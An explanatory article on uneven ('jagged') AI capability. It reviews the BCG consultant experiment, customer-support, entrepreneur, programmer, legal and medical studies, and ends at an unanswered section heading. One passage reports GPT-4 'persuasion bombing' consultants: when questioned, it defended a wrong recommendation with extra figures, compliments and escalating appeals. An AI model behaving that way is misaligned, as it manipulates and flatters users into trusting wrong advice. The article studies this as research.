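# Jagged AI capability: whether unevenly capable AI can have large effects, and what it means for oversight

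## What does it mean to call AI capability jagged?

Artificial intelligence systems do some tasks better than any person and fail at others that look no harder. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. They mostly apply the term to large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and now pictures, and that answer questions, write software and operate computers. A spike is a task or field in which a system is far stronger than its general level, and a valley is one in which it is far weaker.

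GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, has both. In September 2026 the engineer Carter Church gave it a single prompt and a poor scan of a coded letter that Napoleon's stepson had sent to a French marshal in 1809. No historian had deciphered the letter, but Church had the text six hours later. The code has 155 different signs, with several interchangeable ones for each common letter. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that the model by itself found a partial key on the web, catalogued by a historian under what may be the wrong general's name, and worked out the other signs from there. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* estimates that the job could have taken weeks without digital tools. Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking to do it.

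Two months later, *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reported how the same model did on 125 small spatial puzzles, such as moving a sofa round the corner of a corridor. The player solves them by clicking and dragging on a screen. People solved 94.1% of them, taking about 33 seconds per puzzle. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, the best score of the 16 models tested. Most of the strongest models' failures came from misreading the screenshot. A person able to break the cipher would not fail a quarter of these puzzles.

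### The frontier and its yardstick

The word comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that first circulated in 2023. The paper describes the limit of what AI can do as a frontier running through the tasks of a job. A task is inside the frontier if AI help improves the result and outside if AI help makes the result worse. The frontier is jagged because AI's strengths differ from people's, so tasks that seem about equally hard to the people who do them can fall on opposite sides. Both kinds of task can turn up within one piece of work, and the consultants could not easily tell where the frontier lay.

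This definition concerns a person working with AI, while most later writers apply the word to what a system does alone. The two can differ, because a tool that is right seven times in ten may help a user who checks its answers but harm one who simply trusts them on the same task.

Both versions compare AI with humans. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept". By their account, a system that was worse than people at everything by the same margin would be perfectly smooth, and so would one that was uniformly better. They propose a jaggedness index that measures the spread of a system's scores against human performance. The result also depends on which people are used for comparison, since a model that is far better than the average adult at law may only match lawyers.

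People's abilities are uneven too, sometimes more so than those of AI models. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial reasoning about how scenes change when something in them moves. People got 87.2% of questions right when comparing positions, such as which object was closer, but only 71.3% when judging whether objects counted as near. GPT-6 Astra's score fell less, from 94.2% to 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, GPT-6 Astra leads people by 7 to 14 points on this test and trails them by 20 on another spatial test, so "bad at spatial reasoning" is too broad a description of AI.

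The main difference between human and AI unevenness is that human abilities tend to go together. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, someone who does well at one kind of problem usually does well at similar ones, but that inference fails for AI. Exams and job interviews depend on it. One could object that jaggedness is then only a fact about human habits of inference, and that a creature with a different mind would find GPT-6 Astra quite regular. That is probably true, but people assign the work, and they rely on those habits when they do.

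### One word for three kinds of unevenness

People who say "jagged" may mean differences between fields, differences between tasks that look alike, or inconsistency on a single task.

Differences between fields are the easiest to see, with models much stronger in mathematics and programming than elsewhere. Ability can also vary within a field, so how large the differences look depends on how finely one divides the fields. Ding and colleagues sorted their puzzles into five spatial abilities. People scored between 92% and 97% on each, while GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 52% on following moving scenes to 85% on rotating and aligning objects. In *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same model had three tries at each question about a picture. It scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart and 31.7% on a category made up largely of counting. Three people had answered each question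 correctly before it was added to the test.

Uneven performance on similar tasks causes more trouble, because experience gives users less warning of it. A user can get a correct answer to one prompt and then a plausible, confident and wrong answer to a similar one. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) describes such errors as local and opaque, and concludes that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively. Mitchell gives an example from Apple researchers' tests of earlier models. The models found a child's arithmetic problem about picking kiwis markedly harder when it included the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average.

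Inconsistency means that a model's results vary on the same task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. All five answered every question correctly at least once in four tries, but their average score dropped to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

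That stricter score mixes repeated tries with changed wording, and the kinds of unevenness do overlap in practice, but simple arithmetic on the sofa-and-corridor puzzles helps separate them. Ding and colleagues set each puzzle in three fresh versions, and GPT-6 Astra solved all three for 58.4% of the puzzles. If its failures had fallen at random, its 74.1% success rate on single versions would have given a figure of 0.741³, or about 41%. The failures therefore cluster, with the model failing repeatedly on some puzzles and hardly ever on others. For people, the same calculation predicts 83%, and they managed 84.8%, which is roughly what scattered slips of attention would give.

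When answers are easy to check, a user can retry an inconsistent system until it gets one right, but no number of tries will help in a true valley. Church's deciphered letter was easy to check because a wrong key has almost no chance of producing coherent text that fits the history, so he could trust the result.

All these tests were designed to find weaknesses, so they can show that models have weaknesses but not what share of tasks those weaknesses affect. Su and colleagues removed the questions that models had already mastered. Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that at least one model had failed in May or June 2026. When the exam appeared in November, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) already reported significant progress on it.

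### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged AGI"

People noticed that AI capability was uneven long before anyone called it jagged. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers as well as an adult, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, which Morris and colleagues summarize as the observation that high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these abilities, while abstract reasoning is so recent that we do it badly, and therefore admire it.

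Moravec's paradox is a claim about where AI is weak, whereas jaggedness is a looser idea that makes no such prediction. Recent evidence partly fits the paradox, since visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*. But GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, handled complex language tasks well and was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which is not one of the ancient sensory skills that the paradox concerns. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave basic mathematics as their example of something surprisingly hard for language models. Mathematics has since become a strength. Kelly and colleagues list it among the fields where leading models now achieve breakthroughs, and one of their examples is computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

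The terms "jagged frontier" and "jagged intelligence" have different origins. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, traces the first to the consultant study and to Ethan Mollick, one of its authors (*Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, talk, 2025). The second comes from a 2024 social media post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, quoted in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026). Karpathy wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards and others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which". His phrase, which caught on, applied the idea to AI itself rather than to its use at work.

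Examples of jaggedness go out of date quickly, so any statement about an AI weakness needs a date. In April 2026, Metz reported that the leading systems could master none of the game-like puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a new test that ordinary people can solve without instructions. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

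Mollick extended the idea in April 2025, in a passage reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025). He was unsure whether the best models at the time counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with about the breadth of human ability, and suggested calling them "jagged AGI" instead. By this he meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that it often takes a human expert to work out where they are useful. Such a system might have large effects without being reliable at every task.

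### General and transformative

Generality is competence across roughly the range of tasks that people can do. Morris and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a floor. A system's capability floor is the lowest level it reaches on any of the tasks considered, so one very poor result brings it down however high the average. GPT-6 Astra averages 74% over the five spatial abilities, but its floor across them is 52%, and adding more tasks could lower that figure but never raise it. This is one reason why a system with an impressive average can still disappoint employers. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that lead its index of general capability, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

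Here, "transformative impact" means an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whatever kind of AI causes it. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone preferred "transformative AI" to "human-level AI" because AI might have very large effects on society without human-level cognitive abilities. They also distinguished levels of transformation by how much of society changes.

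Under these definitions, a system can be general, transformative, both or neither. Toner notes that some forecasters expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems able to do everything that a human remote worker does. Such systems would be close to general and, if they were cheap and plentiful, very likely transformative. If a year of the same system's work cost ten times a person's salary, the system would be just as general but would change little. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but, as Metz observes, it never replaced the accountant. It is neither general nor, by this standard, transformative.

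A technology can also transform society without being general. The steam engine, for example, only supplied motion. Mitchell describes a school of thought that compares language models to writing and the printing press, which changed society profoundly but gradually. The comparison is imperfect, because a printing press did its one job dependably while people wrote the books, carried them to market and learned to read. A narrow technology transforms society only as fast as people can do the rest of the work. How much this limits AI depends on the effect. Automating a company would require competence at every step, while stealing a secret or proving a new theorem might require brilliance at only one.

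Toner thinks AI could be very disruptive in the short run even if its capabilities stay jagged. Whether she is right depends on which large effects require AI to be at least competent across a wide range of tasks, and which require only that it be very good at a few. This has to be examined separately for the economy, science and security.

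## What did the experiment with management consultants find?

The term "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, in the spring of 2023. Consultants with access to GPT-4, then the most capable model available, did better and faster work on one set of tasks than colleagues without AI, but they got the answer wrong more often on another task. The results first appeared as a working paper that September. The journal *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026, with new grading and a smaller headline gain.

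### How the experiment worked

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of those at the firm who do not manage others. They were early in their careers, but BCG hires only around 1% of applicants, so even the weaker consultants would count as highly skilled almost anywhere else. BCG collected the data and its academic partners analysed them. Three of the paper's nine authors worked for the firm at the time.

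The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of two tasks: 385 developed a new shoe, and 373 advised a fictional clothing company. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of each person's skill. The consultants on each task were then split into three groups. One worked without AI, one had access to GPT-4, and one had access to GPT-4 plus an overview of how to word requests (prompts) to get good answers. Both AI groups had the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, through a company platform that logged their prompts and the responses. Almost all the consultants in these groups (97.6%) used it at least once.

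The consultants had reason to try hard. Those who made an honest effort received a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, unless they were in the bottom 5% of performers, and supervisors heard who was in the top 20%. The consultants gained nothing by working faster, because BCG's appraisals do not reward finishing before a deadline.

The published averages for each group are below.

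| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: coherence of the memo (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

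### Gains on the shoe tasks

In the first arm, the consultants had 90 minutes to do 18 connected tasks. They listed at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market, chose one, described a prototype, divided up the market, wrote slogans and a press release, and finally outlined a long magazine article. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the tasks almost exactly matched the company's product development process. The researchers had pretested the tasks to make sure GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts.

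Three business school students then graded each answer without knowing who had used AI. The group without AI averaged 4.375 out of 10. GPT-4 added 1.31 points, or 29.9%, and GPT-4 with the overview added 1.48 points, or 33.9%.

A percentage gain in a grade depends on how generous the grader is. When GPT-4 did the grading, AI users led by 1.2 to 1.35 points, nearly the same gap as with human graders, but the gain was only 17% to 19% because GPT-4 gave the control group a higher grade, 7.1. Comparing ranks avoids this problem, and it shows that GPT-4 made a very large difference for nearly everyone on these tasks. The paper's test statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant from the GPT-4 group would have a higher quality score than a randomly chosen one from the group without AI about 93% of the time. For consultants who also received the overview, the figure is 98%.

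AI users also completed more of the work, by a reported 12.2%. That increase is relative, and corresponds to about ten percentage points. Nobody in this arm could leave early, so the researchers measured time savings by how long people took to reach the eighteenth question. AI users took about a quarter less time to get there.

Weaker consultants seemed to gain most. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the published improvements as 31% for those in the bottom half on the first task and 11% for those in the top half, and suggests that AI can act as an equaliser. The evidence for this is weaker than for the average gain. The percentages compare each half's scores using AI with the same people's scores on the first task, not with a control group's. People who land in the bottom half partly through bad luck tend to do better next time, with or without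 GPT-4, and those who land in the top half partly through good luck tend to do worse. The final scores do not show much levelling either, since they varied least among the consultants without AI, with a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.61 for those with GPT-4 and 0.52 for those with GPT-4 and the overview. Both halves very probably benefited, but it is uncertain how much the gap between them narrowed.

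Many of the consultants who used AI submitted GPT-4's text almost unchanged. The 2023 working paper compares each submitted answer with the closest text that GPT-4 had given the same person, on a scale where 1 means that the person changed nothing. The most common average was about 0.87, which a consultant could reach by altering a few words. Those who kept more of GPT-4's text also got better grades. BCG reported in its own article on the experiment that for every 10% a submission departed from GPT-4's draft, its author fell by around 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. This is only a correlation. Someone who had gotten an excellent draft out of GPT-4 would have had less to change, and the researchers could not distinguish such people from those who had stopped thinking. Still, a consultant in this arm who noticed which answers got good grades would have learned not to edit GPT-4's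 text.

Consultants using GPT-4 came up with similar ideas, a problem that their individual grades did not reflect. BCG reports that the diversity of ideas was 41% lower among them than among consultants without it. In a simulation in the working paper, 100 separate ChatGPT sessions answered the first question with no human involved, and those answers were even more alike. This may not matter to a firm that wants a single good proposal, but it should matter to one that asks 50 people for ideas in the hope of getting an unusual one.

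### Why the published gain is smaller than the first one

The 2023 working paper reported a larger improvement in quality, of 38% with GPT-4 alone and 42.5% with GPT-4 and the overview. Its abstract rounded this to "more than 40%", and BCG's article also uses 40%. The consultants' answers were the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the grading. In the working paper, each answer had two graders, who gave the control group an average of 4.1 and the two AI groups 1.56 and 1.75 points more, respectively. In the published version, each answer had three graders, the control group's average was higher and the AI users' lead was smaller.

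Most of the change comes from the smaller lead, which shrank by about a quarter of a point. The higher control score explains only a little of it, since a lead of 1.75 points over a control score of 4.375 would still be 40%. The figures for completion, time and correct recommendations hardly changed between the versions.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also had three product or industrial design students, all with experience designing footwear, regrade all 18 tasks, with two of them marking nearly every answer. These graders gave the group without AI about 4.5 and scored AI users 1.61 and 1.75 points higher (36% and 39%). The estimated gain therefore ranges from roughly 30% to 40% depending on the graders, and the lower figure is not necessarily the true one.

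The size of AI users' advantage also depends on what the graders look for. Design students rated the ideas from the first question one at a time, in random order, for creativity alone, and were told to ignore spelling and grammar. The advantage fell to 11.7% and 14%. GPT-4 seems to have helped less with the creativity of the shoe ideas than with the other parts of a product proposal, such as analysis and persuasive writing.

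The graders may have been rewarding polished writing. The researchers controlled for the number of language errors in each answer, which barely changed the results, and found gains in all four types of question (creativity, analysis, writing and persuasion). They take the agreement between business graders and designers as strong evidence that AI text was not simply fooling people. The agreement does rule out the peculiar tastes of one panel, but both panels may have liked fluent prose. There was also no outside measure of success, because nobody made or sold the proposed shoes. The second arm of the experiment did have such a measure, and well-written answers there were not always right.

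### A business case with a misleading spreadsheet

The other 373 consultants advised the head of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with brands for men, women and children. He could invest in only one brand to increase revenue. The consultants had up to an hour to write him a memo of 500 to 750 words that said which brand to choose and why, and suggested what to do with it. They worked from notes of interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial results. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed how to interpret the numbers, and a careful reader of both would reach a different conclusion from GPT-4's.

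The researchers and BCG deliberately designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They started with the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews and reworked it over several rounds until GPT-4, given the instructions and documents, answered incorrectly. According to BCG, the case was complex enough to ensure that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, but a user could still get the right answer by prompting it to think the problem through.

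Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the overview. Overall, the share was 19 percentage points lower among consultants with AI than in the group without it.

The published abstract's wording, that AI users were "19% less likely" to be correct, is easy to misread. The difference was 19 percentage points, as 84.5% of consultants got the case right without AI and about 65% did with it. That is a relative fall of about 23%, which is the number BCG uses. Access to GPT-4 also more than doubled the error rate, from about 15% to about 35%.

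Most AI users still got it right, although the tool's first answer was wrong. If they had done as well as the control group, about 38 of the 244 would have made a mistake, but 85 did. So GPT-4 caused a net total of nearly 50 consultants, or roughly one in five, to answer wrongly. This is a serious effect for a tool that they were free to ignore, but the consultants did not simply believe whatever it told them.

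The size of the harm is less certain than its existence. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 24 percentage points for GPT-4 alone, and about 14 to 35 for GPT-4 with the overview.

The group with the overview did surprisingly badly, given that it had received more help than any other. BCG describes a training session of about 30 minutes, in which the consultants learned good practice, saw an example and tried GPT-4 on the task they had just finished. Those in the business-case arm also saw GPT-4 fail at a reasoning problem and were cautioned against relying on it heavily for such work. They then did about ten points worse than colleagues who had GPT-4 but no training. BCG suggests that the training may have made them overconfident.

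The training may have made people's results worse, but the gap between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.10. If the training made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven. The training also taught people to get more out of GPT-4 while warning them about it, and no group received the warning alone. The safer conclusion is that half an hour of training that included a warning failed to protect people, and it remains unclear whether it did further damage.

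AI users also stopped sooner. People in this arm could hand in their memo whenever they liked, and those with GPT-4 took 31 minutes on average, compared with 38 for those without it. Those who had also been given the overview took 26. Both groups of AI users had about half of their hour left and no reward for finishing early. They also had interview notes that would have led them to the right answer.

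### Wrong answers that read well

Two more groups of graders scored the same memos for how clear, coherent and persuasive the argument was. One group was BCG consultants who had not taken part in the experiment, and the other was business school students. None of them knew which brand was correct.

AI users scored higher on this measure. Memos written without AI averaged 5.86 out of 10, those written with GPT-4 scored 18% higher, and those from the group with the overview scored 25% higher. The group that was wrong most often therefore wrote the most convincing memos. The 2023 working paper called this score "recommendation quality". The published version calls it "subjective coherence quality", which is a better name because a recommendation to invest in the wrong brand is hard to call high quality.

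Memos with wrong answers also scored higher when written with GPT-4. Without AI, they averaged 5.3, and GPT-4 raised the score by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, to around 7. Correct memos written without AI averaged just under 6. This matters to people who check AI's work, because a manager with no time to read the interviews would, on average, have preferred the wrong memos written with GPT-4 to the right ones written without it.

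This last comparison is weaker than the main results because only about 20 people in the control group got the case wrong, so the estimate for wrong answers rests on few memos and has a wide margin of error. Those 20 were also not a fair match for the 85 AI users who got it wrong. Someone who fails a case that most colleagues solve may also be a poor writer, whereas GPT-4 may have misled some capable people who would have written a good memo anyway. The researchers adjusted for how well each person had written on the first task, which removes part of the problem. The finding that GPT-4 made memos more persuasive and less often correct across all participants is much firmer, because it comes from random assignment.

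This also complicates the idea of a task being inside or outside the frontier, since the Kleding memo was outside by one measure and inside by the other. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* treats the persuasive writing as a separate part of the assignment that fell within GPT-4's abilities. That classification is reasonable, but the head of Kleding would have received both parts in one document.

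### How GPT-4 misled the consultants

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the study's lead author, told Somers in *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity* that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The shorter working times fit this explanation, as does the working paper's observation that those who did badly with AI tended to adopt its output and question it less.

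Some participants questioned GPT-4 and believed it anyway, so inattention is not the whole explanation. In informal conversations, many told BCG that they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. BCG points out that GPT-4 made its recommendation first and then generated text to justify it. The justification was therefore poor evidence of how good the recommendation was.

MIT Sloan describes a later analysis that sorts the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the brand case into three types, based on how they used it. "Centaurs" kept control and used GPT-4 for particular tasks. In an example from the working paper, one of them worked out the recommendation first and then gave GPT-4 the facts to turn into a memo. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it throughout, and "self-automators" engaged with it least. Fortune (2026) reports that the centaurs avoided following GPT-4's confident mistakes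 because they relied on their own judgment. The cyborgs sometimes asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then accepted its confident defence of a wrong answer.

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* covers a related study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to verify GPT-4's claims about the brands. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the replies. When a consultant first asked for a justification, GPT-4 typically produced more figures in support of its original recommendation. Its replies to further questions included apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. If the consultant persisted, the replies used a growing range of arguments and appeals. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

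The consultants chose their own way of working, so the results don't show that advising people to work like centaurs would help. People who already understood the case well may have been more inclined to keep control of the work, and their understanding, rather than the method, may have protected them. Finding out would require an experiment that assigned the methods at random. The logs do support the narrower conclusion that asking GPT-4 to check its own answer was a bad test on this case, because the same model had already misread the documents. The interview notes, which everybody had, were a better test.

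### How much can one case show?

GPT-4 helped with the analysis in the shoe tasks, and the failure in the other arm comes from a single business case. The experiment therefore cannot support the conclusion that GPT-4 is good at creative work and bad at analysis. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that having only one task outside the frontier is an inherent limitation.

The researchers selected both kinds of task by how GPT-4 performed on them. They kept the shoe tasks, where the average gain was 32%, because GPT-4 did well on them, and they adjusted the case, where the loss was 19 points, until GPT-4 failed. The results establish that both kinds of task exist in realistic consulting work, and that using GPT-4 on a task it fails can mislead able and motivated people in their own field. They do not show how common either kind is. A firm deciding whether to give its staff GPT-4 would have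 needed to know that, and could not have learned it by averaging the two results.

There is weak evidence that such failures were rare. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper, said in his newsletter One Useful Thing that finding a task on which the AI could not reach the correct answer "wasn't easy". According to the working paper, GPT-4 was so capable that it was difficult to design a task on which skilled people would consistently do better. The evidence is weak because the designers needed a problem that fit into an hour, had one right answer, defeated GPT-4 and could be solved by most consultants. Much of real consulting takes weeks and has no single right answer, and GPT-4 may have been failing at parts of it that nobody could have turned into such a problem.

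Calling the frontier "jagged" also implies that tasks of about equal difficulty for people fall on opposite sides of it. The researchers designed the two sets of tasks to be comparably complex, and a senior BCG partner agreed that they resembled the consultants' daily work. But the paper reports no measurement of how hard the consultants found them, and its drawing of a jagged line between tasks is an illustration that isn't based on data. The researchers' preregistered plan set out the conditions, the outcomes and the main analyses, but it did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. The experiment was therefore a planned test of effects on performance, and the jagged frontier is a natural interpretation of its results.

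The experiment also did not test what happens when someone moves from a task where AI excels to one where it fails, because each consultant worked in only one arm. The paper suggests that losses can arise because AI does so well on neighbouring tasks. This is plausible, since a consultant who had spent 90 minutes getting good results by pasting in GPT-4's shoe proposals might well have trusted it about Kleding.

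The authors expect the results to apply best where people have a fixed amount of time and quality matters more than speed, as at BCG, and less well in call centres or piecework. They also note that the participants were junior, so experienced managers might respond differently, and that the experiment gave participants GPT-4, whereas people who choose to use it when it is optional may not be typical of the staff.

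The experiment used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, which has long been superseded. The published paper includes new grades for the 2023 answers but no trial with a newer model, and it notes that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. The Kleding case may well have done so, and if it has, the results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. They are still good evidence about the consultants, most of whom could solve the case by themselves but who did worse when the AI gave them fluent, mistaken advice. Later workplace trials can show whether that still happens when the AI is right more often.

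## Do later studies of AI at work find the same pattern?

Studies of other workers have also found that AI helps some people and harms others, but who is harmed varies. In customer support, beginners improved a lot, while the quality of the best agents' work fell somewhat. Among small business owners in Kenya, the weaker performers did worse with AI. Experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, though they thought they were working faster.

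### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) followed 5,172 support agents working for a large American firm that sells business software. A tool built on GPT-3 read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The firm introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would give, but it comes from ordinary work over a long period.

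With the tool, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less skilled agents resolved 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents who had worked for over six months without it. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little, but they followed the tool's suggestions more closely over time.

Gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which an agent had seldom met but the tool had seen often enough to learn from. When the tool had too few examples, it sometimes made no suggestion, which probably protected agents from misleading advice on problems outside its frontier. GPT-4, by contrast, gave the consultants a fluent answer whether or not the answer was right.

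*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial of a similar tool, which the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran in early 2024. For four weeks, 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new customer service agents had an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with the assistant identified problems 8.2% faster and received slightly better ratings. But their whole chats were only 1.1% shorter, and customers came back with the same problem just as often. The assistant could not change the outcome much, because company rules still determined what an agent could offer.

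Despite these small averages, the effects differed widely among agents. Agents whose earlier ratings put them in the bottom fifth gained 0.81 points on a five-point scale, while those in the top fifth lost 0.28 points. The exact sizes should be treated with some caution, because the researchers sorted agents by the same kind of rating that they then tracked, and people with lucky scores tend to score lower later. Comparing top agents who had the tool with top agents who lacked it should correct for this. There is also evidence of the loss beyond ratings, since the top agents' customers returned with the same problem slightly more often, by 0.9 percentage points.

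### Advice for small businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyans who ran small businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls. Half got a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five pieces of practical advice. The others got business training guides, and only one participant mentioned a guide when describing changes to their business.

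On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But according to the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, it made results nearly 10% worse for owners who had been doing badly and may have improved them by over 15% for those who had been doing well. These figures are based on owners' survey answers, and the gain is less certain than the loss.

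Both groups asked similar questions, received similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it, but they chose different suggestions. The average owner received nearly two dozen, and the weaker performers tended to pick generic ones, such as cutting prices or buying advertising. The stronger performers found suggestions that suited their circumstances, such as other sources of power during blackouts or a popular new detergent for a car wash. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access".

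This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers, but it would account for the difference from customer support. A support agent gets a suggestion about a common type of problem from a tool trained on other agents' chats. The Kenyan owners had to choose from a long list without knowing which items were good, and the weaker owners lacked the skill to choose well.

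### Experienced programmers

The early results in programming were very encouraging. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) recounts an experiment in which developers using an AI assistant finished a simple exercise 55.8% faster, and a trial with 4,867 developers at three companies that found an average productivity gain of 26%, mostly among juniors. Company trials like this usually count pieces of code submitted, which can rise if people split the same work into smaller pieces.

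Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by fixing the tasks first. The researchers, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, asked 16 developers to list real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They then used a simulated coin flip to decide, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. Most developers who used AI worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

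Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers could also choose not to use the AI whenever they thought it would not help. If they had judged each task well, access to AI could hardly have slowed them down, so at least part of the lost time came from using it on the wrong tasks or for too long.

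The trial involved only 16 people, who knew their code extremely well and worked to high standards, so it is weak evidence about how AI affects a beginner starting a new program. It is also out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers (METR, 2026). The ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster, though both confidence intervals include zero.

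METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to say no. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger than measured. The slowdown had very likely ended by early 2026, but METR could not tell from the trial how large the speedup had become.

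Surveys give much higher figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, they gave medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers could be honest, since a researcher may use AI to build in an hour a chart tool that would otherwise have taken a week but wasn't worth a week of work. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the earlier developers had been, reported the smallest gains of any group.

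Working faster can also create work later. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, cites a study in which developers sped up at first, but their code became more complex and stayed that way.

### Law and medicine

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, upper-level law students did six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, Vincent AI or no AI. o1-preview was an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, while Vincent AI looks up legal sources first. In earlier trials, GPT-4 had mainly made legal work faster, but both of these tools also improved its quality. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

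Students using o1-preview wrote deeper analyses but still handed in some invented material, whereas those using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI. Vincent AI's connection to reliable sources seems to have fixed this problem, which o1-preview's better reasoning had not.

One concern in medicine is that doctors who use AI may perform worse without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI that helps find growths, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. They may have lost some skill, but the study was not a randomised trial, it covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. By contrast, when the tool in the customer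 support study broke down, agents still worked faster than they had before it arrived, apparently because they had learned from it.

### Can people tell which tasks AI will fail?

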